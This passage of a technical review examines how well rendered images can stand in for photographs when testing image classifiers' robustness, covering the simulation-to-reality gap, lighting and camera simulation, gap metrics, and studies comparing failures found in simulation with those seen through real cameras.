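Some of CLIP's 17-point gain may come from a better match between its embeddings and the nearest-neighbour scoring method. This method compares whole embeddings, and CLIP's may reflect a picture's setting and style as well as the object. Before fine-tuning, the photographs closest to a rendered mug may therefore share its setting or style rather than show a mug. Fine-tuning on class labels brings pictures of the same class closer together. A linear probe on the original CLIP would measure how much class information its embeddings held before fine-tuning.

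The thesis also leaves unclear how much of each network the fine-tuning changed. It describes full fine-tuning, but its list of models calls the DINOv2 version a network "with ImageNet-1K classifier head", which could also mean a new final layer on top of an unchanged network. In that case, the two DINOv2 columns would compare different ways of reading features from the same network. Comparing the weights of the two versions would settle this.

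A direct test of the claim would measure how far the embeddings move, relative to the distance between different objects:

r = average ‖z(o, b) − z(o, a)‖ / average ‖z(o, a) − z(o′, a)‖

Here *o* and *o′* are different objects at the same level. A value of 0 means perfect invariance. In the example with the elephant and the penguin, *r* is 3/3 = 1, although the equivariance score is perfect. Leinberger's rendered images already contain the necessary pairs, so calculating *r* before and after fine-tuning would need no new images.

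## What separates a rendered image from a photograph, and what narrows the gap?

The survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) divides the simulation-to-reality gap into two parts. The appearance gap is the difference in how things look, including their colour, texture and brightness. The content gap is the difference in which things appear and where they are. A mug that looks like plastic on an ordinary kitchen table is an example of the first, and a lifelike mug hovering above the table is an example of the second.

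### How things look

Much of the appearance gap comes from light. *The Power of Light* (2026), a June study of lighting in rendered pictures, uses the standard equation for the light that leaves a point on a surface towards the camera:

light out = light emitted + ∫ f · (light in) · cos θ dω

The integral adds up the light that arrives from every direction. The factor *f* is the share that the material reflects towards the camera, and cos θ gives less weight to light that arrives at a shallow angle.

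The incoming light is the hard part to simulate, because most of the light that reaches a mug indoors has already bounced off the walls, floor and table. Path tracing follows many random routes that light could take through the scene, which is accurate but slow. The best pictures in *The Power of Light* took about two and a half minutes each to render. Game engines have only milliseconds per image, so they usually rasterise, which means they work out which surface each pixel shows, then estimate shadows and reflections with shortcuts. The picture may then lack the faint red that a red wall adds to a white mug.

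Rendered surfaces are often too clean. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) rendered screws, washers and other industrial parts from design files, which lack the scratches, rust and wear of the real parts. Simple meshes also lose small dents and seams, and can turn a round rim into a visible polygon. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fine detail varies less among synthetic images than among photographs, probably because synthetic textures are less varied.

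The camera is simplified too. In 2017, Shah and colleagues wrote that AirSim did not simulate the oddities of camera sensors beyond those that Unreal Engine already offered, and planned to add noise and lens models. Pueyo, Cristofalo and colleagues (2020), in *CinemAirSim*, describe AirSim's default camera as a pinhole, which keeps everything in focus. They replaced it with a camera that follows the thin-lens equation:

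1/f = 1/Z + 1/z

When a lens's focal length and its distance from the sensor are fixed, only objects at one distance are perfectly sharp. A 50 mm lens focused on a mug 2 metres away blurs a bookshelf 10 metres away, while a pinhole camera keeps every book sharp. A test rendered with a pinhole camera could therefore exaggerate how much a cluttered background harms classification in photographs.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists other effects missing from rendered images, including lens flare, coloured fringes along edges, and distortion from sensors that read a moving scene row by row. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2026) adds sensor noise, uneven exposure and compression artefacts to the list.

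### What the scene contains

A program that places objects at random can sink a chair into the floor, leave a city street without people or put a desk on a salt flat. *Meta-Sim* (2019) argues that such differences in content cause part of the gap, so better-looking pictures alone won't close it. Its method adjusts the positions and poses of objects until the content of the rendered scenes resembles that of real ones.

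A robustness test should keep some unnatural combinations, because they are the reason for the test. An elephant in a museum may be one of them, but if its feet are below the floor, the image has a second, unintended change.

### When the gap spoils a comparison

Suppose P(v) is a classifier's accuracy on photographs at level *v* of some factor, and R(v) is its accuracy on renderings of comparable scenes. The gap at that level is G(v) = P(v) − R(v). For a change from a side view to a top view, rearranging the terms gives:

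drop on renderings − drop on photographs = G(top) − G(side)

If the gap is the same at both views, the rendered test measures the right drop, however large the gap is. If the gap differs between the views, the test adds that difference to the drop. These invented scores show both cases:

| Pictures | Side view | Top view | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Renderings, slightly plastic look | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
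| Renderings, false highlight from above | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

The plastic look lowers accuracy by 15 points at both views, so it cancels out when the two are compared. In the last row, a material that is too glossy also reflects the ceiling lamp into the overhead camera and hides the object's surface. The gap between render and photograph then grows to 35 points for the top view, and the measured drop in accuracy between views is twice the real one.

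A rendering fault can also hide a weakness in the classifier. If the false highlight appeared only from the side and lowered accuracy there by 20 points, the classifier would score 45% on both rendered views and would seem unaffected by the change of view.

If a classifier's accuracy on photographs falls from 80% at one view to 60% at another, and rendering makes it lose a quarter of its correct answers at each view, its accuracy on rendered images falls from 60% to 45%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the relative drop stays at 25%.

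*The Power of Light* has an example of an effect that depends on both camera and light, although it concerns training. The study trained YOLOv12, a successor to the object detector YOLOv3, on renderings of eight kinds of factory component, then tested it on photographs. One virtual camera looked down in line with the ceiling lights, and the other looked from the side. With empty backgrounds and the brightest light, training on the overhead pictures gave a score of 35.7, compared with 61.2 for the side pictures. (The score is mean average precision, or mAP, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. A perfect detector scores 100.)

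The paper attributes the low score to glare that washed out the surfaces in the overhead pictures. The difference in viewpoint could also have made these pictures less useful for the test photographs, but the viewpoint stayed the same while the overhead camera's deficit ranged from 25.5 points in the brightest light to as little as 12.7 in weaker light. A real camera next to a lamp also records glare, so the deficit may not be entirely due to a rendering fault. A test comparing overhead and side views under such lamps would still need photographs to show how much glare is realistic.

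### Measuring the gap

#### Matched pictures

The most direct way to compare rendered images with photographs is to photograph and render the same scenes. Gondal and colleagues did this for the MPI3D dataset in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). They built a closed, evenly lit cage in which a robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. They took 1,036,800 photographs, one for each combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. They then rendered every scene twice, once as realistically as possible and once in a simplified style.

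Gondal and colleagues used the pictures to train 270 networks that try to describe a scene with separate numbers for separate factors, such as colour and size. Networks trained on renderings did this poorly for photographs. In a later test of a method called DEAR, *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that training on the realistic renderings gave a score of 0.95 when testing on the same kind of rendering, but 0.49 when testing on photographs. Training on photographs, as in a robustness test that uses renderings, gave 0.56 when testing on renderings and 0.96 when testing on photographs. Gondal and colleagues describe the realistic renderings as practically indistinguishable from photographs by eye, so a rendering that looks real to a person can still be quite different from a photograph for a network.

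The renderings were more useful for choosing between networks. When Gondal and colleagues picked the method and settings that did best on the realistic renderings, that choice beat a random one on photographs 72% of the time. Choices made with the simplified renderings did so 78% of the time, so the extra realism brought no benefit here.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no labels for MPI3D's cones and cubes. But a researcher could train a linear probe to recognise the shapes in the photographs, then calculate G(v) for each camera height. This would measure whether the gap interacts with viewpoint, at least in a very plain setting.

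#### Training on one kind, testing on the other

Researchers who don't have matched scenes can train on renderings and test on photographs, then do the reverse, as Wrenninge and Unger did with street scenes. *Synset Signset Germany* does this for the 43 traffic signs it shares with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of real photographs. It has a path-traced and a rasterised version of every rendering. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of a ConvNeXt-Small network.

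| Trained on | Photographs | Path-traced renderings | Rasterised renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Path-traced renderings | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Rasterised renderings | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

A network trained on path-traced renderings scores only 1.6 points lower on photographs than one trained on photographs. (The paper's text gives 1.2, which seems to be the difference between the rendering-trained network's scores on renderings and on photographs.) But the network trained on photographs loses 10.5 points on the path-traced renderings and 12.5 on the rasterised ones. A small gap when renderings are used for training therefore doesn't imply a small gap when they are used for testing.

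Some of that loss may be a real weakness rather than a reaction to the rendering. The renderings include night scenes, overexposure and motion blur, but the signs are still legible, since a network trained on the renderings classifies them almost perfectly. Testing on photographs with the same blur would show how much of the loss comes from the blur. The paper concludes that test data must meet considerably higher demands than training data.

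Synthetic sets also differ a lot in how well they train a network to classify photographs. A network trained on CATERED, a set of signs from the driving simulator CARLA, scored 76.4% on the same photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* suggests that its better result comes from realistic dirt and wear, which an image generator learned from more than 200 used signs. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two sets also differ in lighting, camera effects and many other ways.

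#### Distances between image statistics

A third method compares properties such as brightness, sharpness or noise across two sets of pictures. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match the other. For equally large sets, it is the average difference after sorting both:

W = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

If three renderings all have a brightness of 100 and three photographs have 80, 100 and 120, the averages are equal, but the distance W is (20 + 0 + 20)/3, or about 13, because the renderings are too uniform.

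Such distances measure only how similar the pictures are. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), which turns rendered driving scenes into photograph-like ones, points out that image-quality scores don't show whether a model interprets two pictures the same way.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They compared frames from real drives with matching synthetic frames from ten image generators, using three fixed driving models. For each frame, a program searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of the evidence that mattered to the output. They measured the distance between two frames as the average squared difference between their maps.

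Across the benchmark, frames that looked alike or produced similar outputs did not reliably have similar maps. A steering model could give the same angle for both frames while relying on lane markings in one and something in the sky in the other. The maps depend on the search settings, and the result covers only three models, so it doesn't show how often ImageNet classifiers do this. Still, it means that equal accuracy on photographs and renderings is incomplete evidence that a test is sound.

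### What narrows it

Most of the evidence on how to narrow the gap comes from training a model on renderings and testing it on photographs, the reverse of a robustness test. Hofmeijer and colleagues find that researchers have explored synthetic data much less for testing than for training. A remedy used in training can work by teaching the model to ignore the flaws in the renderings. In a robustness test, the model is already trained, so the renderings have to become more realistic.

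#### Light that bounces

*The Power of Light* isolates the effect of indirect light in two comparisons. In the first, the researchers added a white floor that the side camera couldn't see but that reflected light onto the parts from below. The detector's score on photographs rose by 5.1 points in weak light and 1.7 in medium light, and fell by 1.0 in strong light. In the second, they surrounded the parts with a virtual factory while the overhead camera still saw only the white floor. With the extra reflections, the score didn't change in weak light, rose by 0.7 points in medium light and fell by 5.3 in strong light.

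The study's best score, 75.8, came from strong light in the full factory with the side camera. That was 15.6 points higher than with the white floor alone, but the factory was also visible in the background. The paper acknowledges that the effects of lighting and background can't be separated here. The test set has 167 photographs with labelled parts and 140 without any, so differences of a point or so mean little. Indirect light helped in some conditions, but the gains measured in isolation were much smaller than 15.6 points.

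There is little evidence from classifiers trained on photographs and tested on rendered images. *Synset Signset Germany* reports that one such network scored two points higher on path-traced images than on images rendered without path tracing, which suggests that better lighting slightly narrows the gap for testing.

#### Scans and random materials

Araya-Martinez and colleagues used 4,000 renderings of 32 industrial parts to train detectors, keeping a fifth of the images for validation. They tested the detectors on 508 photographs with 19,672 labelled objects. They trained each version six times and averaged the results. The scores below are mAP@50, which counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area.

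| Shape | Surface | Background | Score on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | Random materials | Random | 95.1 |
| Design file | Materials made by hand | Random | 92.5 |
| Design file | Materials made by hand | Reconstructed from the real site | 92.1 |
| Scan | Scanned surface | Random | 86.6 |
| Scan | Random materials | Random | 92.8 |

The scans scored lowest with their original surfaces. Replacing these with random materials raised the score by 6.2 points. The researchers attributed the difference to the light and shadows recorded in the scanned surfaces.

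Random materials are a form of domain randomisation, which varies surfaces, lights, backgrounds and poses so widely that a photograph becomes another variation. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation improved transfer to photographs more than adding realism did.

This advice works for training but can't be copied directly into a robustness test. As *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes, researchers typically apply the technique to models trained only in simulation, not to driving systems trained on real data. Giving a steel screw a random material makes the picture less like a photograph, and a classifier that has finished training can't learn from it. A more modest version, which varies the lamp's position and the material's gloss within every view, could still help by making a false highlight less likely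 to affect only the top view, though averaging won't remove a fault that all the variations share.

The detectors' scores on renderings were also poor predictors of their scores on photographs. The version with random materials and the version with handmade materials each scored 99.3 on their own held-out renderings, but their scores on photographs differed by 2.6 points.

#### Placement and background

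Physics simulation, which drops the parts and lets them settle under gravity, helped Araya-Martinez and colleagues' detectors more than any other single setting. Removing it from the best version caused the largest drop in performance. Natural resting positions narrow the content gap, and they are just as easy to use in a test, unless the test is about unusual poses.

A realistic background made no clear difference. The score was 92.5 with random backgrounds and 92.1 with a reconstruction of the place where the team took the test photographs. This result may not hold for ImageNet classifiers, because they can learn to use the background in their training photographs, while a detector trained on random backgrounds learns to ignore it.

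#### Simulated camera effects

Noise, blur and exposure errors are easy to add after rendering. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues varied these effects, along with colour temperature and coloured fringes, in synthetic street scenes (*Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, 2018). Detectors trained on the altered images did better on photographs of real streets.

The camera effects added to a rendered image should match those of a particular camera. *VALERIE22* (2023), a set of rendered street scenes, adjusts these effects to resemble those in Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from German and neighbouring cities. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) goes further by calibrating a simulated camera against a real one, reproducing its noise, exposure and darkening towards the corners of the image.

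Kamangir and colleagues chose the effects automatically. They rendered cowpea plants to train a detector of flowers and pods, then searched for camera settings that minimised the Wasserstein distance to field photographs. This narrowed the gap and improved detection. The method worked better on images that kept the renderer's full range of brightness than on ordinary 8-bit images. In an 8-bit image, two petals with brightnesses of 1.5 and 3 times the maximum both become pure white, and darkening the picture later can't restore the difference. With the full range, reducing the exposure to a quarter brings them to 0.375 and 0.75 of the maximum.

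Training on the improved renderings plus as few as five real photographs matched or beat training on real data when the detector was used in a new location. The gains for a new season were smaller. In a robustness test, the researcher can't add photographs to the training set, but can match the camera and apply the same effects at every level of the factor under study.

A camera effect can also be the factor under study. *Synset Signset Germany* varies motion blur in renderings and uses them to test a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. The network's robustness score, based on how often it names the sign correctly, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with moderate blur and 0.84 with strong blur. However, if the baseline images contain no blur at all, part of that drop may come from their unusual sharpness.

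#### Translation and reconstruction

Image translation uses a generative model to make a rendering look like a photograph. It can improve lighting, materials and camera effects at once, but Kamangir and colleagues warn that it can invent or move details near an object's edges. In a test of materials, a translator might turn a glass teapot into a more common ceramic one, making the saved record of its material wrong. Comparing the object's outline with its original mask would catch some changes in shape, but not this change in material.

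*RenderBench* (2026) offers a way to check translated scenes. It pairs real recordings with editable 3D reconstructions of the same places and withholds the matching real video for comparison. Such pairs can reveal changes that a general realism score would miss, but only for filmed scenes.

A researcher without photographs can still check whether rendering shortcuts affect the result by rendering a sample of the side and top views with both a game engine and path tracing. If the drop in accuracy between views differs between the two versions, the engine's treatment of light interacts with viewpoint. If it doesn't, the light is a less likely cause, but the check can't rule out a fault in the 3D model or its materials, which would appear in both versions.

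## Does a failure found in simulation also occur with a real camera?

A finding from rendered images can hold for real cameras in four ways, each of which asks more of the simulator:

1. The classifiers that do best on renderings also do best on photographs.
2. The factors that do the most harm in renderings also do the most harm in photographs.
3. A classifier that fails on a rendered scene also fails on a photograph of that scene.
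4. A classifier's accuracy on renderings equals its accuracy on photographs.

A company choosing between two classifiers only needs to know which is more accurate, but it needs the actual accuracy to state how often its drone will misidentify a van. The order of the list is approximate, because a classifier could score 60% on both simulated and real images and fail on different scenes in each. *SimVerity* (2026), which studies when success in simulation carries over to physical deployment, cites a ladder of simulation validity with "verdict transfer" at the top, meaning that a pass or fail in simulation is also a pass or fail in reality.

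### Do the same models rank highest?

Leinberger compares how different test sets order the same models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two test sets. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with | Multi-Factor | Multi-Color |
|---|---|---|
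| ObjectNet (photographs staged at odd angles) | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| PUG: ImageNet (renderings) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The models' ranking on both rendered sets is closer to their ranking on ObjectNet than to their ranking on ImageNet. To justify the effort of rendering, the rendered sets should also predict the ranking on difficult photographs better than ImageNet does. The thesis gives nearest-neighbour scores for nine networks on all four sets, which allows a rough check.

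| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Multi-Factor | Multi-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, large | 83.3% | 35.0% | 38.3% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, large, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 32.7% | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| DINOv2, large | 81.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| DINOv2, medium | 79.7% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 26.4% |
| Swin, large | 85.3% | 27.1% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| CLIP, medium, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
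| ViT, large | 80.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 15.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| DINOv3, medium | 79.2% | 10.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

For these nine networks, the correlation with the ObjectNet ranking is 0.63 for ImageNet, 0.77 for Multi-Factor and 0.98 for Multi-Color. Multi-Factor's correlation is lower than Multi-Color's largely because of the medium DINOv3 model, which ranks fifth on Multi-Factor and last on ObjectNet. This model's Multi-Color score already looked like an evaluation fault. Without the model, Multi-Factor's correlation rises to 0.90 and ImageNet's falls to 0.50. Nine networks is a small sample, but the rendered sets seem to predict the ObjectNet ranking better than ImageNet does.

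The correlations in the thesis are less certain than its 28 entries suggest. The entries cover only 19 networks, because nine networks appear both before and after fine-tuning. The two entries for the large Swin have identical scores on both rendered sets, so they may be the same model counted twice. If only 19 entries are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the ObjectNet correlation of 0.83, and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for the ImageNet correlation of 0.60.

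*PUG* reports no statistically significant relation between eleven models' accuracy on ImageNet and on the *PUG* renderings. For the images that vary the object's size, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.03, partly because CLIP ViT-L/14 had the third-lowest score on ImageNet but the second-highest on these renderings. But with eleven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so *PUG* could easily have missed a moderate relation like Leinberger's.

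The choice of models also matters. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* gives ImageNet and rendered accuracy for ten networks from just two families, ConvNeXt and Swin. The rank correlation between the two accuracies is 0.82.

A weak relation between results on renderings and results on ImageNet could mean that renderings measure a kind of robustness that ImageNet misses, or that they measure how models react to an artificial look. The agreement with ObjectNet favours the first explanation, since ObjectNet consists of photographs. It doesn't show that the renderings are realistic, because results on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch agree with those on renderings about as well. Models that cope with unfamiliar pictures may simply score better on all these test sets.

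Simulated tests can rank models correctly but understate the differences between them. *FailBench* (2026) tests 13 detectors, many of them vision-language models, on judging whether a robot has completed its task. The real and simulated halves of the benchmark ranked the detectors almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, but the standard deviation of their scores was about a fifth smaller in simulation. A buyer who saw only the simulated scores might pick a cheaper model that looked nearly as good and lose more accuracy than expected.

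### Do the same factors do harm?

A simulator can rank models correctly and still be wrong about what harms them. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, therefore measures sensitivity to each kind of change separately:

I(d) = (highest S − S(d)) / (highest S − lowest S)

S(d) is a model's success rate under change *d*. The least harmful change gets a value of 0 and the most harmful gets 1. Here are invented accuracies for one image classifier:

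| | Fog | Clutter | Top view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings, accuracy | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Renderings, sensitivity | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Photographs, accuracy | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Photographs, sensitivity | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

If a second classifier scores 10 points lower on everything, renderings and photographs will both show that the first is better. They may still show different weaknesses, and an engineer who trusts the renderings will then collect more top views when the real weakness is fog. A measure that rescales every pattern of scores to run from 0 to 1 should always appear next to the raw scores, because it makes a 4-point spread that could be chance look as large as a 25-point one.

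#### A drone at two to nine metres

*Progressive Self-Distillation for Ground-to-Aerial Perception Knowledge Transfer* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets of drone pictures taken at different heights, one simulated and one real. The simulated dataset, AirSim-Drone, has over 1,000 labelled pictures at each height, all with the same light and objects. For the real one, AIRs-Street, the researchers flew a drone along a city street and labelled 25 pictures by hand at each height.

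The task was to assign a class to every pixel, scored with the same overlap measure as in the Synscapes test. The networks in the table were trained only on labelled pictures taken at ground level.

| Height | AirSim score | Street score | AirSim, share of 2 m score | Street, share of 2 m score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 67.2 | 60.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 m | 61.6 | 61.8 | 92% | 102% |
| 4 m | 56.1 | 56.3 | 83% | 93% |
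| 5 m | 51.9 | 45.8 | 77% | 75% |
| 6 m | 47.9 | 41.3 | 71% | 68% |
| 7 m | 44.6 | 40.8 | 66% | 67% |
| 8 m | 41.8 | 40.2 | 62% | 66% |
| 9 m | 38.8 | 36.9 | 58% | 61% |

As the camera rose from 2 to 9 metres, the score fell by 42% in AirSim and 39% on the street. The paper reports 45.7% for AirSim, measured up to 10 metres, and 39.2% for the street, measured up to 9. The main difference is that the score fell smoothly in AirSim but dropped by more than 10 points between 4 and 5 metres on the street. That drop may have little to do with height, because there were only 25 labelled pictures per height, and the sunlight and traffic changed during filming.

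The match is encouraging, but it comes from two separate networks. Hu and colleagues trained one on AirSim's ground-level pictures, with 9 classes, and the other on real street pictures, with 13. Each network was therefore tested on pictures that looked like its training data, unlike an ImageNet classifier tested on renderings without having trained on any. Height is also easier to simulate than glass or fog would be, since geometry alone determines how much distant objects shrink.

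The team's new training method also worked best on both datasets. It raised the average score by 10.3 points on the AirSim dataset and by 8.1 points on the street dataset.

#### Transformers and convolutional networks

*Finding Differences* compares five ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional, with five Swin transformers of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. The researchers use what they call counterfactual simulation testing. They change one setting of a rendered kitchen scene and ask whether a correct answer would still be correct:

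C(v) = images correct in both the reference scene and at level v / images correct in the reference scene

Like the earlier measure of loss among images first recognised, this measure excludes images that the network initially got wrong, so it reduces the advantage of a network that happens to handle renderings better. It can't correct for a rendering fault that appears only at level *v*, such as a false highlight from above.

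ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin when the camera looked down on the object and, on average, when the object turned. Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. The best network in the view from directly above, a large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of the answers it got right with the camera at 45 degrees.

The researchers checked the result for hidden objects on photographs, but not the results for viewpoint and size. They deleted random patches from ImageNet photographs, and Swin again did better, slightly when less than half of the picture was missing and clearly when more was missing. This supports the rendered result, although a photograph with missing patches is not the same as a photograph of a mug behind a book. The paper's supplement complicates this result by describing a newer version of Swin first as nearly identical to the original on hidden objects,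 and then as less robust than ConvNeXt.

#### When "harsh light" means two things

A factor can have the same name in simulation and reality but describe different conditions. The SPEED+ benchmark contains about 60,000 rendered images of a spacecraft called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical mock-up. Some photographs were taken in diffuse light and the others in harsh light from a lamp that imitates the sun. The lamp produces shadows with hard edges, and its reflections off foil and metal produce pure white pixels.

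*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes an attempt to anticipate this harsh light with simulated effects. The effects modelled neither the real harsh light nor the real soft light well, and were closer to the soft light. A classifier's failures under these effects would therefore be weak evidence of how it performs in real sunlight.

### Do the same scenes fail?

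Leclerc and colleagues tested this by re-creating rendered scenes in a real room. They built a 3D copy of a studio, matching its shape, materials and lighting. Inside the copy, they placed 3D models of real objects they had available and rendered them in many positions and orientations. For each object, they chose ten renderings, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified.

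To re-create a rendered scene, researchers put the real object in roughly the right place, then adjusted it using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera's view. ResNet-18 then classified the photographs. In 85% of cases, it was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Half of the chosen renderings were correct, so if the photographs had nothing to do with the renderings and a share *q* of them were correct, the expected agreement would be:

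0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

This is 50% whatever *q* is. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the sample was split equally between simulated successes and simulated failures, the 85% is the average of the rates at which each recurred with a real camera. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so both must be at least 70%, which means that most of the failures the team re-created also occurred with a real camera.

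This is the best direct evidence that failures in rendered scenes occur with a real camera, but it covers only one small network, one room and a limited set of objects. With ten photographs per object, a single photograph changes an object's agreement by 10 points. Even a total of 100 photographs across ten objects would leave a margin of about ±7 points on the 85%, or ±0.14 on kappa, and more if photographs of the same object tend to give the same result.

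The bowl, mug and sandal gave more reliable results than the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest more precise surfaces for the metal objects might improve agreement, but say this would need a larger study. Until then, a simulated failure on a shiny object is less reliable than one on a matt object.

The test varied only the object's position and orientation. It supports the team's findings about orientation more than those about zebra-striped teapots, because it included no photos of a real one.

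Agreement of 100% was probably impossible, because small changes in camera position can change a classifier's prediction and nobody can align a mug by hand to the exact pixel. Removing the mug, putting it back and photographing it again would show how often the prediction differs between two photographs of the "same" scene. If it differed in 10% of cases, an 85% match with the renderings would be close to the best possible.

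#### Failures that the simulator misses

The equal split between successes and failures also makes the simulator look better at finding failures than it might be in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 2,000 rendered scenes, and that 85% of both its successes and its failures hold up in photographs:

| Result on the rendering | Scenes | Correct on the photograph | Wrong on the photograph |
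|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,900 | 1,615 | 285 |
| Wrong | 100 | 15 | 85 |

Of the 370 failures with a real camera, 285 (77%) did not appear in simulation. Actual agreement between simulation and camera might well be higher for a classifier this accurate, because fewer of its correct answers would be borderline. Still, simulation can miss most real-camera failures even when most of the failures it finds also occur with a real camera.

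*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a navigation system tested with altered camera images, first in simulation and then on a physical robot. Of the alterations that made the real robot fail, 67% also caused failures in simulation. The other 28 did not, which implies about 86 real failures in all. The causes may include light and camera behaviour, which also affect image classifiers, as well as friction and the robot's own movement, which don't. The paper concludes that a lack of failures in simulation doesn't prove that an alteration is safe.

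#### A cheaper check

Re-creating simulated scenes by hand is slow, and some scenes, such as an elephant in a museum, are impossible to re-create. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing test in several simulators instead. It counts a failure as valid if it occurs in all three simulators used, and as invalid if it depends on the simulator.

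Results from a single simulator may be unreliable. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that the size and occurrence of failures differed between two simulators, although these also had different car dynamics and driving models.

To check an image classifier's failures, a researcher could render the same scenes in Unreal Engine and Blender and keep only the failures that occur in both. This can't reveal a badly made 3D model, because both renders use the same one. It can also reject real failures, for example if only one of the simulators draws glare properly.

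### Does the accuracy match?

A classifier's absolute accuracy on rendered images doesn't match its accuracy on photographs. The table compares top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs with accuracy on several rendered sets, including NVD, the kitchen scenes used to compare ConvNeXt and Swin.

| Rendered set | Network | ImageNet | Renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Factor | DINOv2, large | 81.1% | 38.6% |
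| Multi-Factor | ResNet-50, classification head | 80.4% | 12.1% |
| NVD | ConvNeXt, large | 86.6% | 43.1% |
| NVD | Swin, large | 86.3% | 36.3% |
| PUG: ImageNet, size images | Swin | 83.6% | 52.9% |
| PUG: ImageNet, lighting images | Swin | 83.6% | 19.1% |

Leinberger interprets the large drop on the renderings as evidence that high ImageNet scores are to a large extent "an illusion of robustness", but most of the drop occurs before any nuisance factor changes. DINOv2 scored 42.5 points lower on Multi-Factor than on ImageNet, and 37.3 of those points were already lost on the baseline images, where it scored 43.8%. Averaged over all 21 settings, the changes of view, material, background, light and fog account for the other 5.2 points.

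Doubtful labels, awkward front views and an artificial look probably all lower the baseline scores. When Leinberger accepts any label from the right broad class, DINOv2's baseline score rises to 59.7%.

The mix of classes differs too. The ImageNet score averages over 1,000 classes, many of them animals, while the renderings show about 50 categories of man-made objects. Some classes, such as drills, are hard to classify even in photographs. A fairer comparison would use only ImageNet photographs of the rendered classes.

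NVD shows how much the score depends on choices unrelated to the network. The objects stand on a dining table, which is itself an ImageNet class, so a network that outputs "dining table" is marked wrong even though the table is in the picture. Counting a correct label anywhere in the top five raises the large ConvNeXt's score from 43.1% to 67.6%. On the images that show objects at full size, its top-five score is 93.8%.

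A model's accuracy may differ between renderings and photographs even when the average across models is similar. Across Leinberger's 28 entries, mean accuracy was 21.4% on the Multi-Factor renderings and 21.8% on ObjectNet's photographs. But the large DINOv2 model scored 7 percentage points higher on the renderings than on ObjectNet, and ResNet-50 scored 6 points lower.

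## When are photographs or AI-generated images the better test?

A researcher who needs unusual test pictures can also pay people to photograph real objects, or use an AI image generator.

| | Rendered images | Staged photographs | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of one factor | Exact | Approximate | Loose, because it depends on a prompt |
| Labels | Correct if the program placed the right object | Need checking | Need checking, since the object may be wrong or missing |
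| Realism | Artificial surfaces and light | Complete | High, apart from mistakes in the drawing |
| Classes | Any with good 3D models | Things people own and can move | Anything the generator can draw |
| Main cost | 3D models and set-up | People's time for every picture | People's time for checking |
| Legal terms | Licences for the engine and 3D models | Photographers' rights, privacy | Generator's terms, possible copies of training pictures |

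### Photographs taken to order

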